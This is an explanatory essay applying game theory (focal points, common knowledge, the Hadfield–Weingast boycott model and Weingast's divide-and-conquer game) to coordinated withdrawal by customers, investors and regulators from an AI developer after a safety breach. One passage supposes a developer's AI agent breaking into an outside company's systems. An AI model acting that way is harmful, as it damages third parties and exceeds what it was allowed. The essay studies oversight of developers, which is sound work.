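# Coordinating customers, investors and regulators to withdraw support from an AI developer after a safety breach

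## When one group's withdrawal is not enough

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They depend on customers to pay for the models, investors to fund computing capacity, and regulators to let them sell their products and shares. Any of these parties can withdraw its support, and may want to after a safety breach, which is an event that a stated rule classes as an unacceptable failure or act by the developer. But a party that withdraws alone may hurt itself considerably while barely hurting the developer.

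One proposed remedy is a public test for whether an event counts as a breach. If customers, investors and regulators can all see that a developer has failed the test, they may withdraw together. Whether this would work depends on what each group has at stake, and answering the question requires some game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### What each group supplies

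Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it applied for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and had to publish its finances.

Anthropic's biggest customers are companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Most of that revenue depends on usage, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than planned could leave the company short of cash and closer to default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights this risk from the filing. A customer can withdraw by cancelling or just by sending its work to a competitor's model. Beam AI, which sells software and so is not a neutral source, advises firms to check each automated workflow separately, because some will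 run on a substitute with little trouble and others rely on behaviour specific to Claude.

Investors have supplied Anthropic with $141 billion, of which $131 billion is still on hand by thezvi's count. They can withdraw support by selling their shares or refusing to invest more, but selling to another shareholder takes no money out of the company. It can only lower the price at which the company next raises funds. New shareholders also cannot outvote the founders and the trust that elects most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. An investor who leaves gives up any later gains, and one who sells after everyone else gets a poor price. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu remarks that the company is asking investors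 to fund a race to more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could outpace safety. Investors who buy despite that warning may not sell after a single bad incident.

Regulators control permissions that a developer needs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, decides when Anthropic's share registration takes effect, though it oversees disclosure to investors and does not judge AI safety. Other authorities can restrict who may use a model or bar a developer from government contracts. Taking these steps has drawbacks for governments too. Public agencies lose a tool they use, the developer may sue, and a country that acts alone may lose the business to one that does not.

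Some rough arithmetic shows why a single group may not be enough. Suppose every customer left and the investors stood by. The cash on hand would replace revenue at the third-quarter rate for almost eight quarters. Suppose instead that investors refused all new money. Customers would still be paying $16.8 billion a quarter, and thezvi reports that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, by $3.9 billion. (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year, but thezvi traces about $72 billion to changes in the book value of liabilities as the company's stock rose.)

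These cushions offer less protection than they appear to, because Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, by thezvi's estimate, which is about six times its cash. The commitments include up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI over terms running into 2029 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036. If customers and investors withdrew together, Anthropic would still owe this money but have neither revenue nor new capital to pay it. One customer leaving alone might have no noticeable effect, because a company short of computing capacity can sell the freed share to someone else.

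### Focal points

Suppose a party wants to withdraw if and only if enough others do. This is a coordination problem, and people can fail at it even when they all want the same thing.

The classic treatment is *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling considers a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. The wife will go where she expects her husband to go, and he knows this, so working out where she would go if left to herself doesn't help him. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Such a place is a focal point, an option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out, without any agreement.

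Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When he offered a prize to partners who named the same side of a coin, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. He told others to meet a stranger in New York on a given day, without specifying a place or hour. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them picked noon.

In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview (Steelman, 2005), Schelling explains the New York answer by noting that many of his respondents were students in New England in the 1950s, when men's and women's colleges were mostly separate, couples met in New York, and their trains arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. A focal point therefore works for a particular audience at a particular time, and an event that software buyers see as the obvious moment to leave may not seem so to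 a pension fund or a ministry.

People also coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to find a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met. Four chose crossroads, each a different one. A customer looking at several competing definitions of a safety breach, none more prominent than the rest, is in much the same position as those four.

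Coordination may be harder when the parties want different things. In another version of the coin game, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Of the players who would earn more from heads, 16 of 22 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would earn less. Schelling rightly stressed how many people accepted the smaller prize for the sake of a match. But pairing these players at random produces a match only about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% in the first coin game, where interests were identical, and 50% from tossing coins. The samples are far too small to put weight on the exact figures, but a one-dollar difference seems to have removed a good part of the players' advantage over chance.

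A third party's suggestion did much better. In this puzzle a man has lost $16, the finder wants half as a reward, and each must write down a claim without talking to the other. If the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. A respected mediator with no power over either proposes $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and tells each that the other is getting the same proposal. All 15 respondents went along with it. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes a published rule could move people without enforcement, although the players had one mediator and a few dollars to divide.

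Schelling saw the same mechanism in riots. If the police would arrest any leaders, a crowd needs another signal for when to act. An "incident" can provide one by making everyone confident that others will act too. A serious AI failure might do the same for customers and investors, but it might not if they cannot tell whether others see it as serious.

### Common knowledge

The mediator's remark that he was telling both sides the same thing matters because it let each side know what the other had been told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each might think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

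Announcing what everybody already knows can change what people do. Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns diners at a barbecue, two of whom have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, and everyone is too polite to mention the sauce. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, since each could see the other. Neither moves at the first ring. Each can then reason that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces, realized that she was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. Since the other did not, each concludes that her own face is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

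When customers have all read about the same failure at an AI developer, each may privately think it unforgivable. But no customer knows whether the others agree, or whether the others know that customer's own view.

### Two customers, both of them needed

We can now put numbers on this. Two companies buy from a developer that has committed a breach. If both leave, the sanction succeeds, and each company gets something worth *b* to it, such as a safer supplier in future. If only one leaves, the sanction fails. Leaving costs *k* either way. With *k* = 2 and *b* = 5, the first company faces these results:

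| | The other leaves | The other stays |
|---|---|---|
| **It leaves** | *b* − *k* = 3 | −*k* = −2 |
| **It stays** | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability the first company assigns to the other leaving. Leaving is then worth *p*(*b* − *k*) − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which simplifies to *pb* − *k*, and staying is worth 0. So the company leaves only if *p* is greater than *k*/*b*, which is 0.4 here. This threshold is its tipping belief. At *p* = 0.3 it expects to lose half a unit by leaving, and at *p* = 0.6 it expects to gain one.

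There are two stable outcomes. If each expects the other to leave, both leave and both are better off by 3. If each expects the other to stay, both stay, and neither would have done better by leaving alone. The breach and their preferences are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ. A focal point that is common knowledge can raise each one's expectation that the other will leave above 0.4. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, base their case for a public rule on a two-buyer boycott of this type.

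Coordination is harder when leaving costs one company more than the other. Suppose the second company has built its products around one model, so its *k* is 4 and its tipping belief is 0.8. The first company's tipping belief is only 0.4, but it must now consider whether the second is 80% confident that the first will leave. The more reluctant company in effect sets the standard for both. If leaving costs the second company more than 5, it will never leave, however clear the signal.

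### A million customers, none of them needed

Now suppose there are a million customers instead of two companies, and the sanction succeeds if half of them leave. In practice, no single customer's choice decides whether it succeeds. A customer who believes the sanction will succeed with probability *q* can expect *qb* − *k* from leaving and *qb* from staying, so staying is better by *k*, whatever *q* is. Even if success is certain, leaving yields 3 and staying yields 5.

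This is free riding, which means gaining from a sanction while others bear the losses from it. No tipping belief exists in this case, because leaving is not worthwhile even for a customer who is certain that the sanction will succeed. If all million customers reason this way, nobody leaves and everyone gets 0, though a complete walkout would have given each of them 3.

In both cases, a customer gains by leaving if *db* is greater than *k*, where *d* is the probability that this customer's own departure decides the outcome. With two companies, *d* is the chance that the other one leaves, and a good signal can raise it. With a million customers, *d* stays close to zero whatever the signal. If it were one in 100,000, a customer who would lose 2 by leaving would need a benefit of more than 200,000. A focal point can therefore solve the problem for two companies, but it doesn't help with a million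 customers.

Schelling illustrated the second problem with hockey players who would not wear helmets. He described it to Steelman as a case where everyone might wish to be compelled to do what nobody would do individually. Besides compulsion, another solution is to make some of the benefit depend on leaving. If a customer who stays with a disgraced supplier after most others have left loses 5 in reputation, and most others leave with probability *q*, the average loss from staying is 5*q*. The loss from leaving is 2, so the customer leaves once *q* passes 0.4. This restores the coordination problem, which makes a signal useful again. How many customers would suffer for staying is an empirical question, and the effect probably differs between a bank and somebody with a monthly subscription.

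Real developers face a mix of the two cases. A lender, a very large customer or a regulator with sole authority over a permission may be pivotal, but most subscribers and small shareholders are not.

### Where the positions part

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how to act on it. They disagree about whether the interests of customers, investors and regulators are close enough for a single signal to prompt all three to withdraw, since a group that would lose more than it gains by withdrawing will ignore the signal. They also disagree about whether a rule is needed at all, given that a shocking incident or each party's own judgment might be enough. Another disagreement is over who declares that a breach has occurred, which matters a great deal if rival declarations would scatter people like the ones who chose crossroads. Finally, they disagree about how exact the definition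 of a breach has to be before a customer can trust that others will interpret the same event the same way.

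## The case for a public rule that defines a breach

The most careful argument for a public rule comes from *What is Law?* (2012), in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast conclude that law does not need a state to enforce it. They argue that if an institution publishes a classification of which acts are wrongful, ordinary people can deter those acts by refusing to deal with whoever commits them, even if the institution has no power to punish.

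Their example is a seller with two buyers, but they note that the seller could also be a landlord tempted to take too much of the harvest, and the buyers his serfs. Weingast had built a similar game in 1997 about citizens and a government that oversteps its constitution. An AI developer and the parties that support it roughly fit the same outline.

### Why one boycotter fails and two succeed

*What is Law?* by Hadfield and Weingast (2011), an earlier draft of the article, explains the mechanics most clearly because it follows one buyer who starts a boycott and another who must decide whether to join.

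In each period, every buyer pays a price *P* in advance for something worth *V* to it, and honest delivery costs the seller *c*. With probability *h*, the seller gets a chance to save *c* by delivering something the buyer regards as a breach. If the seller does so, the buyer has paid *P* for nothing. Everyone discounts next period's money by a factor *d*.

Suppose *V* = 20, *P* = 10, *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.9 and, for now, honest delivery costs 6. An honest seller earns 4 from each of two buyers every period, and cheating one of them brings in an extra 6. If only the cheated buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses 4, which is worth 3.6 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers stay away, the loss is worth 7.2 today, which is more than the seller gains by cheating.

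More generally, a lone boycotter fails when *c* is greater than *d*(*P* − *c*), or *c* > *dP*/(1 + *d*). Two boycotters succeed when *c* is less than 2*d*(*P* − *c*), or *c* < 2*dP*/(1 + 2*d*). With these numbers, two boycotters are needed and are enough when *c* is between about 4.7 and 6.4. Below that range, one customer can deter a breach alone. Above it, two can't deter a breach with a boycott that lasts one period, although a third boycotter would raise the upper limit to about 7.3. So a public rule helps only when a breach saves the seller too much for one party to deter it, but not too much for all of them together.

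The buyers in this example would keep buying even from a seller who cheated at every opportunity. Four times out of five they would receive a good worth 20, so they would get 16 on average for a price of 10. That leaves them a gain of 6 per period, which they give up by boycotting. Many AI customers are probably in this position, since a model can be well worth its price to a company that doesn't fully trust its developer.

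### How closely the rule must match each buyer's own standard

Hadfield and Weingast assume that buyers disagree about what a breach is. Each buyer has a private standard that depends on circumstances the others can't see. In one of their examples, a manufacturer has learned to have its supplies arrive just as it needs them. It may consider delivery within ten days a breach, even though other buyers think it is fine.

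Without a public rule, if the manufacturer boycotts the seller, the other buyer doesn't know whether to join and the seller doesn't know what it should have done differently. A public rule solves both problems, although it is unlikely to match anyone's private standard exactly. The rule's convergence with a buyer's standard, *r*, is the share of actions the buyer considers breaches that the rule also defines as breaches. If *r* = 0.5 for the manufacturer, the rule covers half of the actions the manufacturer considers breaches.

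Now suppose the seller avoids everything the rule prohibits. Buyers suffer only the breaches that the rule misses. Each buyer had been losing an average of 4 per period to cheating (a one-in-five chance of losing 20), so the buyer's average gain rises from 6 to 6 + 4*r*.

If a buyer sees that the other has already begun a boycott, it gives up one period's gain of 6 by joining. In return it gets an extra 4*r* in every later period, which is worth 36*r* today at *d* = 0.9. So it joins if *r* is at least 6/36, or about 0.17, which means the rule needs to catch only one in six of the things this buyer minds.

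Starting a boycott is much riskier. The starter goes without the product for one period alone and for a second while it waits to see whether the other buyer joins, so it loses 6 + 5.4 = 11.4. Its reward begins a period later, so it is worth only 32.4*r*, and the starter gets it only if the other buyer joins. If the starter thinks the other buyer will join with probability *p*, starting is worthwhile only if *r* is at least 11.4/(32.4*p*), or about 0.35/*p*.

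Both figures agree with the general conditions in the draft. If *M* stands for (1 − *h*)/*h* − *P*/(*hV*), which is 1.5 here, the follower needs *r* ≥ *M*(1 − *d*)/*d* and the starter needs *r* ≥ *M*(1 − *d*²)/(*pd*²). The starter's requirement depends heavily on how confident it is:

| Starter's belief that the other will join | Convergence the starter needs |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 |
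| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Below 0.35 | More than 1, so it never starts |

The table can also be read from right to left. A buyer's tipping belief for starting a boycott is 0.35 if the rule matches the buyer's own standard perfectly, and 0.5 if the rule catches only 70% of what the buyer objects to.

Unlike Schelling's separated couple, who would have been happy with any meeting place they both expected, these buyers won't accept just any rule, because they can always keep buying from the cheating seller and collect 6 per period. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, coordination is necessary but not sufficient. The starter has to want the rule and also believe that the follower will want it. Choosing a rule that suits only itself is self-defeating because it lowers the chance that anyone joins.

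The results depend heavily on how common breaches are. If *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the follower needs *r* to be at least 0.44 instead of 0.17, and at 0.05 it needs a perfect match. When breaches are rarer still, no rule is good enough to justify a boycott. This does not necessarily rule out boycotts over the worst AI failures, even if they are rare, because the model limits the damage from a breach to the value of the purchase. The requirement depends on the average loss that the buyer itself expects to bear, so a breach probability of 0.01 with a loss of 200 would give the same requirement as a probability of 0.1 with a loss of 20.

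### Punishing a wrong done to someone else

Neither buyer cares what happens to the other, but the one that follows the other into a boycott makes the same calculation whether or not it was the victim, because the boycott protects it in future. For example, if a developer leaks a hospital's data, a bank might suspend its own contract so that the developer expects the same treatment if it ever leaks the bank's data.

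This explains why buyers would establish a rule, but they need a further reason to keep enforcing it. Once the seller is behaving well, a buyer might prefer to overlook a single lapse, particularly one that harmed someone else. Hadfield and Weingast argue that buyers keep enforcing the rule because of what others would infer if they didn't. Buyers' needs change over time, so nobody can be sure that the rule still suits everyone. If one buyer fails to boycott when it should, the other concludes that the rule no longer suits that buyer and stops boycotting too. The seller sees this and goes back to cheating. At *r* = 0.5, a buyer who skips a boycott saves 6 but loses protection worth 18.

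Game theorists often use a different solution, in which people punish anyone who fails to punish an offender, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Weingast used it in 1990 with the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North. Hadfield and Weingast exclude it from their model, partly because it is hard to explain why anyone would adopt it. Buyers with private standards would also disagree about when a punishment was due.

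The model's solution depends on buyers treating one missed boycott as proof that the arrangement is over. That may be too strict for real customers, who sometimes stay because a contract has eight months to run. If buyers know this, a missed boycott is weaker evidence that the arrangement has ended. Nobody ever boycotting is also a stable outcome, as in the simpler game with two companies. Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, a short review on a law and economics site, therefore describes the model as an existence proof, not an empirical prediction. The model shows that a good rule makes joint withdrawal possible, but not how likely it is.

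### What the rule has to be like

The same incentives determine what kind of rule can work. It must be general enough to cover the situations that each necessary party worries about, because if it protected only one buyer, the other wouldn't help enforce it. Abstract wording also helps, since whoever writes the rule can't see the buyers' private standards and has to leave room for needs nobody has mentioned. If a rule for AI developers only listed ten notorious incidents, customers would have to guess whether a different incident counted as a breach.

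The rule must also stay the same for longer than the developer needs it to. The developer only needs to know which rule applies while it is deciding how to behave, so it could cope with a new rule every period. Buyers who join a boycott give up the product now and benefit over many years, so they need to know that the rule will still protect them later.

Hadfield and Weingast's appendix can be used to calculate how much doubt the arrangement can survive. When *c* is 6, a seller who cheats expects to lose 7.2 if both buyers are certain to boycott. If each buyer has a 20% chance of finding that the rule no longer suits it, the expected loss falls to about 5.8 and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The limit is about 17%. The seller's temptation returns well before the buyers lose interest, since at 20% they would still be willing to boycott with an *r* of only 0.21.

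The institution must be open to hearing from customers like the just-in-time manufacturer, which will expect little from a rule unless it can explain its unusual circumstances and have them count. The institution must also publish the reasoning behind its rules and verdicts. Each party has to predict how the institution would classify a new event and be confident that the others will predict the same thing, which is hard to do from a list of verdicts without reasons.

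Hadfield and Weingast add that whoever applies the rule should have no interest in the outcome, so a buyer can't offer a standard that it controls, even one close to what the other buyer wants. This objection is stronger for a test that a developer runs on itself. There must also be a recognized way to reach a single answer in unclear cases. Hadfield and Weingast's later article gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the Law Speaker did this. People disagree about whether AI breaches need such an official.

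The argument for these requirements doesn't rely on fairness, although they resemble a familiar list of legal virtues. Even a buyer who doesn't care about equal treatment wants the other buyer to find the rule worth enforcing.

There may be no rule that meets the requirements. Hadfield and Weingast give three possible reasons: the parties' private standards may be too far apart, the institution may be erratic or open to bribery, or the transactions may be too complicated to classify consistently. AI incidents could easily be too complicated, since even specialists may take weeks to establish what a model did and why. People may also be unsure whether others will follow a new rule or stick to their old habits.

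### Medieval merchants

In *Law without the State*, Hadfield and Weingast (2013) use their model to reinterpret historical cases, including trade in medieval Europe. A merchant who sold inferior goods could leave town and be out of reach of any court, so merchants relied instead on the "law merchant", customary rules applied by private judges. These judges held their position because they knew commercial practice. The relevant community was quite small, often one guild or the participants in one trade fair.

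Milgrom, North and Weingast argued in 1990 that the main task of such an institution was to pass on information about who had cheated, so that later traders could punish them. Hadfield and Weingast accept that this is enough if everybody agrees on what cheating is. But traders may disagree about whether a late cargo is the seller's fault, or whether a storm excuses it. They then need someone to classify the conduct as well as report it. Hadfield and Weingast's examples of institutions that could supply medieval merchants with a common standard include the law merchant, the Dutch merchants' guild and the Archbishop of Hamburg. They suggest that these institutions competed because merchants could choose among them.

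Merchants could use a similar threat against rulers. A ruler who seized one foreign merchant's goods lost that merchant's future taxes, but as trade grew, each merchant's taxes mattered less to him. The threat to leave remained effective only if the merchants would all leave when he wronged any one of them. Similarly, as an AI developer's customer base grows, losing any one customer matters less to it.

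There are reasons not to rely heavily on this history. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review of the 1990 article, notes that some research doubts whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. State enforcement eventually replaced it. Refusing to deal with a cheat may also have been easier for some medieval traders than for a software company today, which loses something by giving up the best available AI model. Hadfield and Weingast point out that in the economist Avner Greif's account of the eleventh-century Maghribi traders, traders lost nothing by punishing a cheat, since anyone who hired a known cheat would be cheated too.

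### Applying the model to an AI developer

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, everyone sees every delivery, but customers of an AI developer see little of how it trains and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Weingast also assume that buyers never make false accusations, setting aside the possibility that a buyer might threaten a boycott over honest conduct to extract money. Hidden breaches and false alarms both give people reason to want an official finding before they act.

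A boycotter in the model also has no other supplier, so it gets 0 until the boycott ends. Real customers can usually buy from a rival developer. If a customer gains 4 per period from the rival's product, it loses only 2 by boycotting. The follower then needs an *r* of just 0.06, and a starter who thinks the odds are even needs about 0.23 instead of 0.70. Competition among developers could therefore make joint withdrawal much easier.

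Switching costs have the opposite effect. Suppose there is no worthwhile rival product, and a customer that leaves must also spend 10 on rewriting its software. As a follower, it would need an *r* of 0.44. To start a boycott, it would need to be at least 66% sure of being joined, even under a rule that matched its own standard exactly.

Another difference makes a developer harder to deter than the model's seller. The seller cheats one buyer at a time, while a developer that skips a safety test exposes all its customers at once. With a cost of 6 per buyer, cheating both buyers together saves the seller 12, and a one-period boycott by both costs it only 7.2. To deter it, they would have to stay away for two periods, which would cost it 13.7. Because each buyer would have to endure a longer boycott, even a follower would need an *r* of 0.35, about twice the original figure. This may still be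 achievable, but buyers would have to keep up the boycott after their initial anger had faded.

The buyers' incentives also depend entirely on harm to themselves. If a developer's AI agent breaks into the systems of a company that is neither a customer of the developer nor an investor in it, customers have no selfish reason to join a boycott unless they think something similar could happen to them. This is true even if a rule clearly classes the break-in as a breach and the customers disapprove of it. Regulators are supposed to care about outsiders, so they are important to any scheme meant to protect the public as well as the developer's customers.

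### Who is pivotal

Deterrence in the model requires both buyers to take part, so neither can leave the work to the other. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they haven't solved the problem of free riding in larger groups. Their partial answer is that a free rider also loses something, because its absence makes others doubt whether the rule still has support. They conjecture that deterrence could survive in groups small enough for people to notice who is missing, a condition that a million subscribers would not meet.

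Defenders of a public rule can answer that they don't need the million subscribers. According to Hadfield and Weingast, the rule has to be worthwhile only for the parties whose participation is essential. If two buyers out of three can deter the seller, a rule that is worthwhile for those two is enough.

The number of essential customers depends on how much the developer gains from a breach. Suppose that skipping a test saves it 10% of one quarter's profit. At *d* = 0.9, customers who provide a little over 11% of its profit could deter this by leaving for a quarter. A few large companies might together provide that much. If the breach saves half a quarter's profit, the boycotters must provide about 56%, and a coalition that large is much harder to assemble. Anthropic's biggest customers are companies, which helps because companies are easier to observe than households. But the reply only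 works if a small number of them provide enough of the revenue.

A developer is easier to sanction while it still has to raise money than just after it has done so. When Anthropic applied for its listing, it had enough cash that no investor could have stopped it that quarter by refusing new money. But its computing commitments are far larger than its cash, and if revenue fell short it would have to go back to investors or lenders. At that point, refusal by a few of the largest might well be enough to stop it.

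Computing suppliers may have the most power. If one of them provides a large share of a developer's capacity, its withdrawal interrupts service even to customers who wanted to stay. However, suppliers such as Amazon and SpaceXAI would give up a lot of revenue by withdrawing. A supplier that could halt the developer alone wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone. This is the case where *c* is below 4.7 and one boycotter is enough. A public rule might still give such a supplier a justification for acting.

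I expect the reply to succeed for some breaches at some developers, particularly where a few large customers could switch to a rival cheaply.

A small group of that kind could also talk to each other, which the model's buyers cannot do. As far as competition law lets them cooperate, they would then need a public rule less.

A rule that relies on a powerful few to enforce it may not protect anyone else. Hadfield and Weingast observe that if the two buyers needed for enforcement belong to an elite and the third is a peasant, the rule can ignore wrongs to the peasant and still work. A rule that needs only a few large companies and funds could likewise leave out harms to ordinary users. But they also consider a seller who is equally likely to end up able to sell to any two of the three buyers. The peasant could then be essential to enforcement, so the rule has to protect him too. An AI developer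 may depend mainly on funders while it is building data centres and mainly on customers when it has to pay the bills. If nobody knows whose support will be essential when a breach occurs, the rule has to be worth enforcing for all of them.

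## The objection that the groups want different things

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers help one another because the seller might cheat any of them next. An AI developer often has more control over whom a breach harms. After a serious failure, it can compensate its largest customers and give subscribers nothing. It can also skip a safety test that mainly protects the public, which saves money for its shareholders. Anyone who gains from a breach, or loses nothing, has a reason to keep supporting the developer.

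Weingast studied this problem in politics before he worked with Hadfield. His *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem that citizens find hard to solve by themselves because of the differences between them.

### A ruler who shares the proceeds

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can take from neither group, from one, or from both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group that challenges loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups challenge.

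The payoffs here come from Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, who based them on Weingast's. If the ruler behaves, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. If he takes from A, A loses 6, but half of that goes to waste and only 3 reaches him. He then gives 1 to B to keep it on his side. The table shows what the ruler, A and B receive, in that order, when he takes from A:

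| | B accepts | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **A challenges** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

B gets 9 by accepting, whatever A does. If B challenges, it gets 8 if A accepts and 7 if A also challenges. B therefore accepts. A expects this and accepts too, because it would only lose 1 by challenging alone. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6, but the total for all three falls from 22 to 19.

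A greedier ruler, who takes from both groups, is easier to stop. If nobody resists, he gets 12 and each group gets 2. A group that challenges him gets 7 if the other joins it and 1 if not, so its tipping belief is only one in six. But in the table, B has no tipping belief, because it would do better by accepting even if it were certain that A would challenge. Favouring some parties so that they don't join the injured ones is called divide and conquer.

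In a single round, the ruler doesn't even need the bribe. Without it, B would get 8 by accepting and 7 by helping A, so it would stay out. Many of an AI developer's supporters will be in B's position after a breach, because the breach happened to somebody else.

### Resisting on someone else's behalf

B's calculation can change if the game goes on indefinitely. Suppose each group challenges every transgression, including the ones it profits from, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group fails to challenge a transgression, both stop challenging permanently, and the ruler takes from both in every later period.

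B gets 7 today and 8 in every later period if it challenges, or 9 today and 2 in every later period if it accepts. Challenging therefore gives up 2 now to gain 6 in each later period, which is worthwhile if the discount factor *d* is above 1/4. At *d* = 0.9, the figure used for the boycotting buyers, those later gains are worth 54 today. The ruler can't easily offer B enough to change its choice. Even if he handed B all 3 units that reached him, B would still resist at any *d* above 0.4.

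But B resists only because it expects to be exploited if it doesn't. Cason and Mui point out that it is just as stable for the ruler to take from A forever and for B to accept this. B then gets 9 in every period, more than the 8 it would get from an honest ruler, so it has no selfish reason to object.

Suppose that joint resistance would end the transgressions permanently, and that if B accepts, it either becomes a permanent victim from the next period or stays the favourite. At *d* = 0.9, B should resist if its probability of becoming a victim is above about 17%. At *d* = 0.5 the threshold is 43%, so a patient party needs less suspicion that it could be next to justify resisting, and the level it needs is modest.

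Weingast applies his argument to England's Glorious Revolution, which illustrates how this suspicion arises. The Tories largely supported the Crown when it moved against their Whig rivals in the early 1680s. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties helped to replace him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed acts that a king must not commit. Weingast (2005) returns to this case in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* when he discusses how constitutions often emerge from crises. The parties that need a public rule may not agree on one until those the ruler once favoured have been hurt too.

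### What happened in the laboratory

Repetition can also help the ruler. If B challenges him, he can make B his next victim and start favouring A. B then has to hope that A will challenge the ruler in return, and if A doesn't, B's payoff drops from 9 to 2. Cason and Mui ran experiments to find out which effect is stronger.

Their data cover 522 students at Purdue and Monash universities, including 144 from an experiment they had published in 2007. These figures come from the 2012 working paper, which was followed by a journal article in 2014. Each group had one leader and two responders, who played for real money with the payoffs above. The instructions used neutral wording, calling the responders' options "X" and "Y".

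Some students met new partners every period. Others stayed together for 50 periods, or for eight, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of these arrangements the two responders could each send the other a private message before choosing, stating which option they intended to pick. Nothing held them to it. These are the average rates after the first 20 periods:

| Grouping | Leader transgresses: no messages | Leader transgresses: messages | Both resist divide and conquer: no messages | Both resist divide and conquer: messages |
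|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 50 periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same group for 8 periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group until the die ends it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Repetition alone did little, and even in the best case leaders transgressed about two-thirds of the time. When the relationship had no fixed end, the closest match to a business relationship, the transgression rate fell from 92.5% to 87.9%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A single non-binding message between strangers was about as effective as 50 periods together without messages, and combining messages with repetition worked best.

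Sessions varied widely around these averages. Among the six sessions in which groups stayed together for 50 periods and could send messages, the transgression rate ranged from 10% to 94%. Both responders resisted 89% of the attempts in one of those sessions and at most 15% in each of the others. The resistance figures count only attempts that leaders made, so they leave out leaders who had already been scared off. Even so, the students played a small, stable game in which they could see everything that happened, and they failed to stop most transgressions.

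Leaders soon learned to take from one responder rather than both. When they took from both in the first ten periods, the responders jointly defeated them 69% of the time. After that, 95.5% of transgressions were divide-and-conquer.

The favoured responder's message mattered far more than the victim's. Across the four arrangements with messages, joint resistance followed in 25 of the 1,107 cases in which only the victim announced an intention to resist, and in 337 of the 571 cases in which both did. After an AI breach, a protest by the injured customers may therefore persuade very few others to join them, while a statement from a large customer that escaped harm could have a substantial effect.

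That customer would be taking a risk. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period games in which the leader transgressed at least six times, excluding games where the leader backed down. In nine of these, the leader opened by dividing the responders and met resistance only from the favoured one, and in eight of those nine he then turned on that responder. They tested how much the threat of retaliation mattered by shuffling the responders' labels every period, so that the leader couldn't tell who had defied him. Without any messages, the favoured responders' resistance rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

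An AI developer knows who its customers are and can see their usage fall well before they cancel. If demand exceeds its computing capacity, it can give disloyal customers the lowest priority. Customers would then have good reason to keep their plans private until enough of them were ready to withdraw.

Favoured responders sometimes resisted even when they had only one round with their partners, which a purely self-interested player would never do. Cason and Mui suggest that some people dislike seeing a transgressor profit and will pay to prevent it. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) found the same rates of resistance and transgression when groups made every decision instead of individuals. Messages between the responders could still help. These results are mildly encouraging for coordination among companies and ministries,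 which might be expected to be more hard-headed than individuals. However, the groups were made up of students, who had no shareholders who might object to the expense of resisting.

### One dollar in a hundred

Differing interests cause trouble even when everybody wants to coordinate. Schelling found hints of this in a coin game with a few dozen people. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich examined it more systematically in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008).

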